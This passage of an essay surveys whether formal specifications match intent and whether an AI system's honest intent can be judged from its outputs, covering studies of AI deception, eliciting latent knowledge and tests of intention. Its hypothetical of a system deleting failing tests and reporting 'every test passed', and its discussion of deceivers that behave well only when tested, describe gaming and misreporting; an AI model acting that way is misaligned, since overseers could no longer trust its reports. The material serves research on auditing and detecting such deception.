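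De Millo and colleagues also object that a proof that a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, they wrote, when a program fails, programmers change it in light of the specification or change the specification in light of the failure. After enough of these changes, the proof compares the program with a specification that has been altered to fit it. A programmer who started with the empty-list program and wrote down a property of its output could easily choose "increasing order".

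Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer gave a more abstract argument in *Program verification* (1988), which distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove things about it. A program, as he used the word, is a causal model of that structure that runs on a physical machine. No proof can guarantee what the machine will do, because proofs relate formal objects only to other formal objects.

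Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, apply Fetzer's reasoning about hardware to the other end of the process, where a formal statement has to match what somebody meant.

### The regress

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody has an informal requirement Q, such as "sort this list", and a formal specification S. Does S match Q?
2. A machine can prove that two things match only if both are formal. So somebody writes S′, a formal version of Q.
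3. The machine proves that S and S′ accept the same answers.
4. It remains to show that S′ matches Q, which is the same kind of question as in step 1.
5. Either somebody writes yet another formal version, and the problem returns, or a person judges without proof that one of these texts means what was intended.

Kallel and El Louadi call this the grounding regress. They conclude that nobody can mechanise the check for faithfulness, even in principle.

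As an argument about proof, this is convincing, because a derivation starts from written premises and an unwritten intention can't be one of them. But people rarely need a proof that they have been understood, and the regress still allows a good deal of evidence. Critics made a similar reply to Fetzer in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*, complaining that he had wrongly taken the purpose of program verification to be an absolute guarantee.

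Step 3 can help a great deal even though it doesn't end the regress. Suppose two people each write an unfaithful specification one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right 81 times in 100 and both wrong once. If a machine then proves their specifications equivalent, the chance that both contain the same mistake is at most one in 82, or about 1.2 per cent. This calculation assumes De Millo's condition of independence. If both people misread the same ambiguous sentence, or two copies of one AI model wrote both versions, they may be wrong together nearly ten times in 100, and the proof of equivalence then adds almost nothing.

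The judgement in step 5 can also be much narrower than "this formal text means what I intended". A person who couldn't define sorting can still see that an empty list is not a sorted version of 3, 1, 3, which is enough to show that the first specification in the table is unfaithful. Approving examples never proves faithfulness, since some lists always remain untried, but each correct result rules out some ways the specification could be wrong.

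Step 2 assumes that a machine can compare only formal texts. This is true of a proof checker, but a language model can compare two English sentences, and researchers can measure how often it gets the comparison wrong. Kallel and El Louadi anticipate this objection and reply that people had to decide which informal and formal statements match before anyone could score a model on matching them. They are right that this requires human judgement, but people can make those judgements once, on a benchmark, and apply the measured error rate to new cases, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

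### Running the specification on examples

The most direct test of a specification is to check whether it accepts answers known to be right and rejects answers known to be wrong. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested specifications this way. They gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked them to specify each problem instead of solving it. The agents wrote their specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Verus specifications are logical statements that normally can't run, so the researchers extended the tool to turn each one into a program that accepts or rejects particular cases.

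A specification of this kind has a *precondition*, which describes the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which describes the correct outputs for each. The researchers illustrate how either part can be wrong with the task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. Counting from 0, the leftmost 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 is at position 1. If the postcondition requires only that the answer point to a 20, it will also accept position 3. A precondition that requires each number to be larger than the one before will reject this list, even though it is valid.

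The tests came in four kinds: valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and incorrect outputs. Some were official competition tests. Others came from "hacks", inputs that human competitors had devised to break programs that had already passed the official tests. A specification succeeded only if it classified every case correctly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8 per cent of the problems. The other leading models managed between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent, and open models between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent.

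These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. But the agents often failed to write a faithful specification even for problems they could solve in code. For those problems, writing the check was harder than writing the answer, contrary to the usual claim that verification is easier than generation. The comparison isn't quite even, because a program only has to handle valid inputs, while its specification must also rule out invalid ones. Still, a company that asks an AI system for both the code and the specification can't assume the specification is more reliable than the code.

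Agarwal and colleagues also found that fewer specifications passed when they used more test cases and more varied ones, and that the hacks exposed faults the official tests had missed. The 77.8 per cent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. When they asked a language model to judge the specifications by reading them, it missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

Testing outputs alone can miss a fault in the precondition. A proof that a program meets its specification shows only that the output satisfies the postcondition when the input satisfies the precondition. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes, including one that always returns an empty list. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a specification by hand as a control. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every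 incorrect one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. The control shows that this fault is possible, though the researchers note that it doesn't show how often AI systems make this mistake.

Their main study compared four ways of getting the model GPT-5.6 Sol to write specifications in Lean, on 350 tasks from two existing collections, VERINA and CLEVER. They first checked whether Lean accepts each specification as well formed, which is the easiest property to measure. Depending on the method, between 85.2 and 95.8 per cent of attempts produced a well-formed specification on the 189 VERINA tasks, and between 68.9 and 90.1 per cent did on the 161 CLEVER tasks. These rates are upper limits on the share of attempts that produced a faithful specification, but we can learn little else about faithfulness from them, since all four specifications in the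 sorting table would be well formed.

Nair and colleagues also measured how closely each specification resembled a reference written for the benchmark, but this measure proved unreliable. On VERINA, one method ranked second of four when they averaged all its available scores, and last when they used only the 32 tasks on which all four methods had scores. Resemblance is also a weak test because specifications with different meanings can look very similar, as "increasing" and "strictly increasing" do.

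Examples can help write a specification as well as judge one. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model splits each informal description into small requirements and writes tests for each. For "find the most frequent element", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no other element occurs more often, and that a stated rule settles ties. Given the list 1, 2, a specification without the tie rule accepts either number, so it fails the test for that rule. The failure identifies the missing requirement, and the model repairs only that clause. With Claude Opus 4.5, this method scored 86.6 per cent on VERINA's specification task, and across models it improved on earlier methods by up to 31.8 percentage points.

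The expected answers for these tests come from running a reference program, which a language model may have written. If that program breaks ties wrongly, the tests will introduce the same mistake into the specification. Ye and colleagues limit this risk by using the program only to label particular outputs, never as a source for the specification's wording.

In all these studies, someone could tell which answers were right. Codeforces, for example, has years of official tests and of competitors trying to find errors in one another's solutions. To test a specification of honest intent this way, an auditor would need reports whose authors' intentions were already known, including some by deceivers skilled enough to fool a reader.

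### Translating the specification back

Amster and colleagues tried a method that needs no examples. When a language model is shown a requirement and a specification together and asked whether they agree, it tends to read the requirement into the specification. If it has been told that the program should sort, for instance, it tends to interpret the specification as requiring sorting, whether or not it does. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore uses two models. The first is given only the specification and translates it into plain English. The second compares this translation with the requirement.

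In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The specification has the right structure but a wrong index. The first model, which had not seen the requirement, wrote that the result contains every element except the last. The second model then only had to detect the mismatch between "front" and "last".

To measure how well this works, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal text (a program contract in Dafny or a theorem statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq). Some pairs matched, and in others one side had been altered so that they no longer did. All the defective Dafny pairs still passed Dafny's verification. About a third of the pairs were controls, in which the formal text was reworded without changing its meaning. Without these, a model could have scored well just by detecting edits.

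The score, macro recall, is the average of two rates: the share of matching pairs that the tool approves and the share of mismatched pairs that it disputes. A tool that approved everything would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
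| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

When the second model also saw the specification, the scores fell by 1.4 to 4.5 points, which supports the reason given for keeping the two readings apart. But the advantage shrank with stronger models. Among four judges that did see the specification, the strongest gained almost nothing over a single call with good instructions.

Because the score averages two rates, a method can score higher while catching fewer mismatches. Most of claimcheck's gain came from approving more of the faithful specifications. On Lean, it caught 88.4 per cent of the mismatches, while the single model with the list caught 95.9 per cent. Claimcheck is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, but an auditor who worries more about missing a defect than wasting an hour might do better with the single model, despite its lower score.

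### Independent readers

The remaining test is to have a competent person read the specification. How much work this takes depends on what there is to read, and Kallel and El Louadi measured it for a prominent case. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The Lean files contain no unproved steps.

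OpenAI put the formal statements and their proofs in separate files so that readers could check the statements separately. Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. In principle, a reader who trusts Lean can ignore more than 99.7 per cent of the text. Checking is much easier than producing in this case, as much because of good engineering as because of the nature of proof.

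The small part that remains is hard to read. Lean users share a large library of standard definitions that many mathematicians have inspected. The statement files import this library, but they also introduce 218 local definitions for 38 theorem statements. One file, on a problem that matters to cryptography, defines its own versions of Turing machines and the class NP. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with its usual meaning, because if the file defines NP incorrectly, a proof of the theorem may not establish the intended result.

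The project's own metadata give its review status as "agent-reviewed", which means an AI system did this reading. Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a version of the disproof that they had digested and verified themselves. Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that the metadata don't prove that no human ever read the August statements, and that two cases from one company are a small sample.

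#### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results shows what can happen when nobody with the right training reads the statement in public. Alain Connes had conjectured that the von Neumann algebra built from a certain kind of infinite group determines the group. OpenAI's model disproved this by constructing different groups with the same algebra. Within a day, a critique denied that the constructed groups were of the right kind. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, described tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and then giving complete Lean proofs of two objections to it.

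Each side now had files that Lean accepted. If Lean's rules are consistent, they can't prove both a statement and its negation, so at least one side's formal statements did not mean what that side thought they meant. Compiling the files could not show which side was mistaken. People argued about where the critique came from because it seemed machine-written and its institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some asked language models who was right.

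Kallel and El Louadi, writing four weeks later, treated the dispute as unresolved. It has since ended in OpenAI's favour. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, disproved the conjecture with a different pair of groups, found independently with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that OpenAI's groups are of the required kind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that one reviewer judged OpenAI's construction sound, and add that the conjecture would now be false even if someone found a flaw in that construction. The reference site MathWorld lists the conjecture as disproved.

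A careful reader could probably have settled the matter sooner. The disputed property is that the group and all but one of its conjugacy classes are infinite. Kallel and El Louadi found that the formal statement, which is 223 lines long, includes this condition and defines it in the standard way, but they thought an auditor couldn't settle the dispute from the statement alone. If the definition is standard, though, Lean had already checked the property that the critique denied.

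#### How often readers find a mismatch

*Paper2Lean* (2026) measures faithfulness in more routine work, using a system that formalises whole research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimisation compared 494 of the system's proved statements, from 20 papers, with the originals. They judged 473 (95.7 per cent) faithful. The other 21, spread over seven papers, each had a complete proof of something other than what the paper claimed.

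Some mismatches are very small. Kallel and El Louadi cite one from an unusually careful project, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack equal balls. The proof bounds the density of any packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. In the proved version, the constant c may depend on the packing, but the intended statement needs one c that works for every packing. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant".

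In other cases the formal theorem is right, but readers may think it proves more than it does. In December 2026 OpenAI published six papers on "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal theorem is that at least one such sphere exists. That is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also argue that there are infinitely many, which the Lean proof does not cover. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching Lean theorem needs five, so Lean has checked a weaker version of that step.

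Readers make mistakes too. An early reviewer of another of OpenAI's ten results found what looked like a serious error in a probability formula. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after looking at the typeset page.

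When a formal specification disagrees with the informal text, the error may be in the text. *ProofLoom* (2026) reports on the formalisation of 33 pieces of mathematics from a textbook, research papers and notes. The work exposed 28 discrepancies in the sources, such as conditions that an argument needed but the text left out. The original authors had already corrected three of them in later versions. A disagreement is therefore a reason to ask whether the author would still stand by the requirement.

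#### Whether there are enough readers

Kallel and El Louadi's larger worry is that AI systems make proved statements ever easier to produce, while an expert still needs about as long as before to read one properly. If ten specialists can each spare 20 hours a month and a statement takes 20 hours to read, they can read ten statements a month, however many the models produce. Kallel and El Louadi propose that authors use library definitions wherever these exist, and that journals name the person who certified each statement.

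Better layout can also save readers time. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, proposes that every named idea in a text have one definition under the same name in the formal version, and that every appeal to a lemma in the text match a use of that lemma in the formal version. This shows readers which parts of the two versions to compare, though it doesn't establish that they agree.

Machine screening could reduce the load further. At the rate in *Paper2Lean*, 43 of 1,000 Lean statements would be unfaithful. If the benchmark results carried over to these statements, claimcheck would flag about 160, including 38 of the unfaithful ones, and miss the other five. The single model with the list would flag about 320 and miss two. Experts would have far less to read in either case. But most of the benchmark's defects were deliberate edits to correct texts, and honest mistakes may be harder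 to spot. Deliberate deception may be harder still, because a generator with access to the same screening tool could keep rewording an unfaithful statement until it passed.

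## Deciding whether honest intent can be judged from outputs

Before anyone can write a faithful specification of honesty, they have to decide what they mean by the word. Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a program that comes with 40 tests. The system reports to a manager, who will release the program if she believes that nothing failed. It might write any of these reports:

- A mistake. The system writes "All 40 tests passed." Three failed, but a faulty testing tool displayed them as passes, and the system relied on the tool.
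- A lie. The system writes "All 40 tests passed." It has read that three failed, and it wants the manager to release the program anyway.
- A misleading truth. The system deletes the three failing tests and writes "Every test in the suite passed." The other 37 did pass, and the system chose these words so that the manager would think nothing had failed.

| Report | Is it true? | Does the system believe it? | Does the system aim to mislead? |
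|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | No | Yes | No |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Misleading truth | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Truthfulness* means saying what is true, whatever the speaker believes. *Honesty* means saying what one believes. Honest intent, as before, means not trying to make anyone believe something one thinks is false. The mistake is honest but untruthful. The misleading truth is both truthful and honest, but its speaker lacks honest intent.

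*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines truthfulness and honesty as rules about a system's statements. A system is truthful if it states only what is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Neither rule mentions a listener, so the report about the deleted tests satisfies both.

Philosophers draw a similar line between lying and deceiving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most common definition of lying requires a person to state something they believe to be false, so leaving something out doesn't count. Deception also takes forms that an auditor who looks only for lies will miss. The definitions in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* include true but misleading statements, actions that give a false impression, and deliberate silence that leads someone to a false conclusion. *Mechanistic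 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds the feint in sport, which deceives an opponent without a word.

The mistake and the lie in the example are worded identically. An auditor with the true test results can see that both are false, but can tell them apart only by knowing what the system had read. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents working under pressure, uses this kind of evidence. Its annotators look for statements to the user that the record of the agent's work shows to be materially misleading. They don't count reliance on a corrupted tool result that the model had no reason to suspect, and they count silence as concealment only if the model knew the missing fact. The benchmark makes no claim about the agent's subjective intent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also leaves intent out of its definition, because researchers have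 not settled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful.

These are sensible choices for a benchmark, and a good log is often enough to tell a mistake from a lie. But an auditor also wants to know how the system will behave when the log is poor, which depends on the system's aim.

### Two systems with the same outputs

The central argument against judging intent from outputs takes two lines:

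1. Two systems produce the same outputs in every tested case, and only one of them intends to deceive.
2. A checker that sees only those outputs has the same evidence about both systems, so it gives both the same verdict, and is wrong about one of them.

A faster computer can search more assignments of a formula, but no checker, however capable, can find a difference between two identical transcripts.

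Real systems behave partly at random, so Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the argument in terms of probabilities. A set of tests can verify a hypothesis about how a system would behave in every possible interaction only if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities to the data those tests could produce. Suppose the system's behaviour can depend on a signal that correlates, even imperfectly, with being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Then, under stated assumptions about how flexible the system is, there is another hypothesis on which the system behaves the same way during the tests and differently elsewhere.

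Santos-Grueiro adds that tests are still informative, because they narrow the possibilities to a set that they can't divide any further. Nobody knows the starting numbers in practice, but suppose a training process could have produced 100 systems, all equally likely, of which ten intend to deceive. The tests expose seven of the ten, and every honest system passes. A system that passes is then one of 93, of which three are deceivers, so the risk has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3. If those three can recognise this kind of test, running ten thousand more of the same kind will leave the risk at about 3 per cent.

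The argument shows that outputs on the tested cases are not enough to establish honest intent, but intent may still be detectable in other ways. The two systems may behave differently in an untested situation, or their internal activity may differ in ways that researchers can learn to read.

The argument also does not show that the deceptive twin is likely. For any finite set of sums, one can imagine a calculator that gets all of them right and every other sum wrong, but people use calculators anyway. Nothing would make a calculator start failing exactly where the testing stopped, whereas a deceiver that can recognise tests has a reason to do so, and the argument therefore deserves more weight in auditing than in engineering generally.

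Ordinary competent systems can also share all their tested behaviour and differ later. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example in which a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Call them A and B. The AI has learned exactly how well each works for its usual patients: A succeeds for 40 per cent of them and B for 60 per cent. It now has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two different causal models of the disease fit everything that anyone has observed:

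| | A succeeds | B succeeds | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| Patients on the drug, one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Patients on the drug, the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

The AI will choose the treatment it believes to be better, but its past behaviour doesn't reveal which model it has. That behaviour does limit the advantage the AI could expect from B to between −40 and +80 percentage points, and in other cases such limits are tight enough to rule out a choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can't infer from behaviour alone how much harm an AI expects its decisions to do. An auditor who wants to know whether a system expected its report to mislead someone has a closely related problem.

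### Inferring a goal from a choice

An observer can't work out what a system wants from its behaviour alone, even if they know what it would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about AI systems that try to learn what people want, but their proof applies to any agent.

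They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* R represents the agent's goal by giving a value to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns that goal into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to infer R from it.

Take a single choice. A system finds a failed test and can report it or hide it. It reports it. At least three pairs of goal and planner fit:

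| Value of reporting | Value of hiding | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest value | Report |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest value | Report |
| 0 | 0 | Reports, whatever the values are | Report |

The system in the second row wanted to hide the failure but always chooses the action that serves its goals worst. Observing more choices doesn't help, because the same three constructions fit any amount of behaviour. Every possible goal also fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores goals and produces the observed behaviour.

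The obvious reply is that the second and third rows are contrived, and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. The main result of the paper is that this preference doesn't single out the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the behaviour by applying the planner to the goal. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
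2. Given the behaviour, a few lines of code are enough to write down pairs like the three in the table. So these contrived pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Given the true pair, one can reverse the sign of the goal and make the planner reverse it back. This takes hardly any extra code, so the true goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

They also argue, without proof, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The whole argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the true pair is very short.

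They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as sensible planning, and that observation alone can't supply them. People must share many of these assumptions, or they would not agree about one another's motives as often as they do.

An auditor can rule out the second row by assuming that the system is competent, which is fair if it performs well at hard tasks. This doesn't rule out a competent deceiver, which values hiding failures but reports this one because it expects someone to check. The auditor could distinguish this system from an honest one by watching it when it expects no check, if the auditor could arrange that. The theorem also assumes that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation, which no auditor does. An observer with that knowledge could look for harmful acts directly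 and would have little need to know the system's goal. The result matters most when an auditor infers a goal from tested cases and uses it to predict what the system will do in untested ones.

Recent work mostly accepts the result and supplies the missing assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses agents whose goals are already known to learn how goals lead to behaviour. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) assigns probabilities to the objectives a language model might have, measures how much each round of evidence reduces the uncertainty, and flags prompts for which the inferred objective is unreliable. It successfully audited a model trained to be less toxic. Applying the supervised method to deception requires examples whose intent is already known, as does testing a specification of honest intent.

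### The direct translator and the human simulator

Perhaps an auditor could train the system to answer truthfully and then ask it for the facts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check. Their example is the SmartVault, a building with a diamond inside and an AI system that operates its doors and defences. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People approve the plan if the diamond still appears to be there in the forecast.

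Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might lead to a thief taking the diamond and putting a photograph of it in front of the camera. The forecast would look fine, but to predict the picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that the camera will show a photograph. So the researchers add a second part, the reporter, which can access the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

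Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into terms people understand. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Case | In training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | "It is there" | "It is there" |
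| A thief carries it off in plain view | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | Yes | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect photograph | No | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which people can't label reliably because they would be fooled too. Adding more examples that people can check won't separate the reporters, because the human simulator also gives the right answer whenever a person can work it out. If the labellers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, which copies those mistakes.

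This doesn't show that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translating would be the more natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected this one because it could fail.

Several repairs are meant to make training prefer the translator without a label for the last case. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations a person would consider possible to describe. Its answers vary a great deal, but none of the variation comes from reporting what the predictor has worked out.

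*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty exactly, as accurate reporting of beliefs in a causal model. It proves that no training method that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is perfect. So an exact definition of honesty doesn't by itself give developers a way to ensure it. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that make honesty likely, or methods that use more than behaviour.

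*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight is, from weak to strong, and then asking it in use for what an ideal evaluator would want. This may well help, but the model has to extrapolate from evaluators that exist to one that doesn't, and nobody can provide labels for that extrapolation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) separates "X is true" from "author A wrote X" in the training data, and treats the truth of X as one possible cause of A's writing it. A single fact can then explain what many sources wrote, which should favour explaining the text through facts over imitating its authors. The argument for this depends on assumptions about how facts and writing are connected, including that the same fact affects different sources through a shared mechanism.

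Christiano and colleagues chose a question about the outside world, where a diamond is, because it raises fewer difficulties than what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". People can at least label the easy cases about diamonds with confidence, whereas even the easy cases about honest intent are open to dispute.

### Defining deception and intention exactly

None of this means that nobody can define intent. In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and three colleagues published a formal definition of deception for causal models of games, which are diagrams of what affects what, with a payoff for each player. As restated by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a system S deceives a target T about a proposition if:

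1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

Here, a player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees the move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the target attacks after a retreat but not after a defence, a weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it always defends and the target never attacks.

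When the signaller is weak, this is deception. The target acts as though the signaller were strong, which is false. The signaller intends to prevent an attack, because the signaller would rather retreat and collect all 3 points if the target were certain not to attack. The remaining clause holds, somewhat oddly, because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour expresses no belief that it is strong.

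A short program can apply this definition to the game by going through every possible setting, and it always gets the right answer. So all four blanks in the form for NP problems are filled in. This is a real counterexample to the claim that deception can't have a formal specification. But a strong signaller and a weak one both defend, so the program couldn't detect the deception from outputs. It can do so because its input includes the payoffs, the players' policies, an honest policy to compare with, and the signaller's type. An auditor who wanted to apply the same clauses to the report on the 40 tests would need corresponding facts:

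| Clause | What the auditor would have to know |
|---|---|
| The system intentionally caused the manager's decision | What the system would have written if she had been certain to release the program anyway |
| The manager has a false belief | Whether any test failed, and whether she would have acted differently if she had known |
| The system does not believe what she believes | What the system would have written if it had seen different test results |

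The clause about the manager is the easiest to check, because the auditor can rerun the tests and ask the manager. The other two are harder to check because they are about what the system would have done in circumstances that did not occur.

The definition also differs from honest intent in two ways that matter to an auditor. It requires the target to end up with a false belief, so a system that tries and fails to fool an alert manager has not deceived her. It also requires only that the system not believe the proposition, rather than think it false, so it covers a system that says whatever works without regard to the truth.

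#### Testing what a system intends

The clause about intention needs its own definition, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives one. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it if that other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. But he would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

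The full definition compares expected utilities. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative. Let Y be a set of outcomes, fixed as they would turn out under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed,

and no smaller set would do. The set is there because people often act for several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone. The definition also covers means to an end: a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to stay on. This is important for deception, since a deceiver usually wants the false belief only for what it leads to.

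To use the inequality, an auditor has to know the system's utilities and how it models the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version that uses only behaviour. The auditor fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. If its behaviour changes, the agent intended the outcome.

They apply this to an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the far end of the level. In ordinary play, an agent that wants the coin behaves the same way as one that just wants to reach the end. When the researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for what it did. This is the best answer to the same-outputs argument, because the agent's output in a new situation revealed a difference that could not be seen in its earlier outputs.

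Ward and colleagues also tried the method on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

Another of their tests gave a more doubtful result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. The researchers offer two explanations, and on both, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already had this knowledge. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have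 led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness.

The two versions of the definition are guaranteed to agree only if the agent always does what is best for it, however the situation changes, and departs from an alternative only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well this describes language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a language model's beliefs change easily with the context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recommends caution with the word "deception" unless an experiment can show that the system privately held an accurate view while giving a false one.

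Intent is even harder to judge when the system may be deceptive. The CoinRun researchers actually moved the coin, whereas an auditor of a language model usually just tells it that something has changed, such as that the manager has already approved the release. A system that suspects a test can give whatever answer will look innocent.

The method can still produce useful evidence, as Shkolnikov (2026) found in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The paper begins with a system that deceives without intent. One coin flip decides whether it trades on inside information, and another decides whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, and anyone who judges only by the output will call it deceitful.

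In the experiment, a model plays a trader who has used a secret tip and has to say whether inside information reached it before the announcement. Shkolnikov varied whether the manager already knew about the tip, since a denial can't mislead her if she does. When she did not know, Gemma's preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So whether a denial could mislead her affected the models' preference, which is close to what an auditor wants to find out. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, at 59 and 25 points with positive wording and only 8 and 1 with negative wording. He also measured preference from the scores a model gives to possible answers before one is picked at random, which many companies don't show outsiders.

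Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments can't identify whose objective the deception served, because the objective may have come from the prompt or the training data. This matters for deciding whether a model is an agent in its own right, but it matters less to a manager deciding whether to believe a report, since being misled does her the same damage wherever the objective came from. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead applies the definition of intent to an algorithm's design, where the test is whether its designers built it that way in order to cause an outcome. This is easier to investigate, but it would miss a system that learned to deceive without anyone having planned it.

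### Holding AI systems to truthfulness

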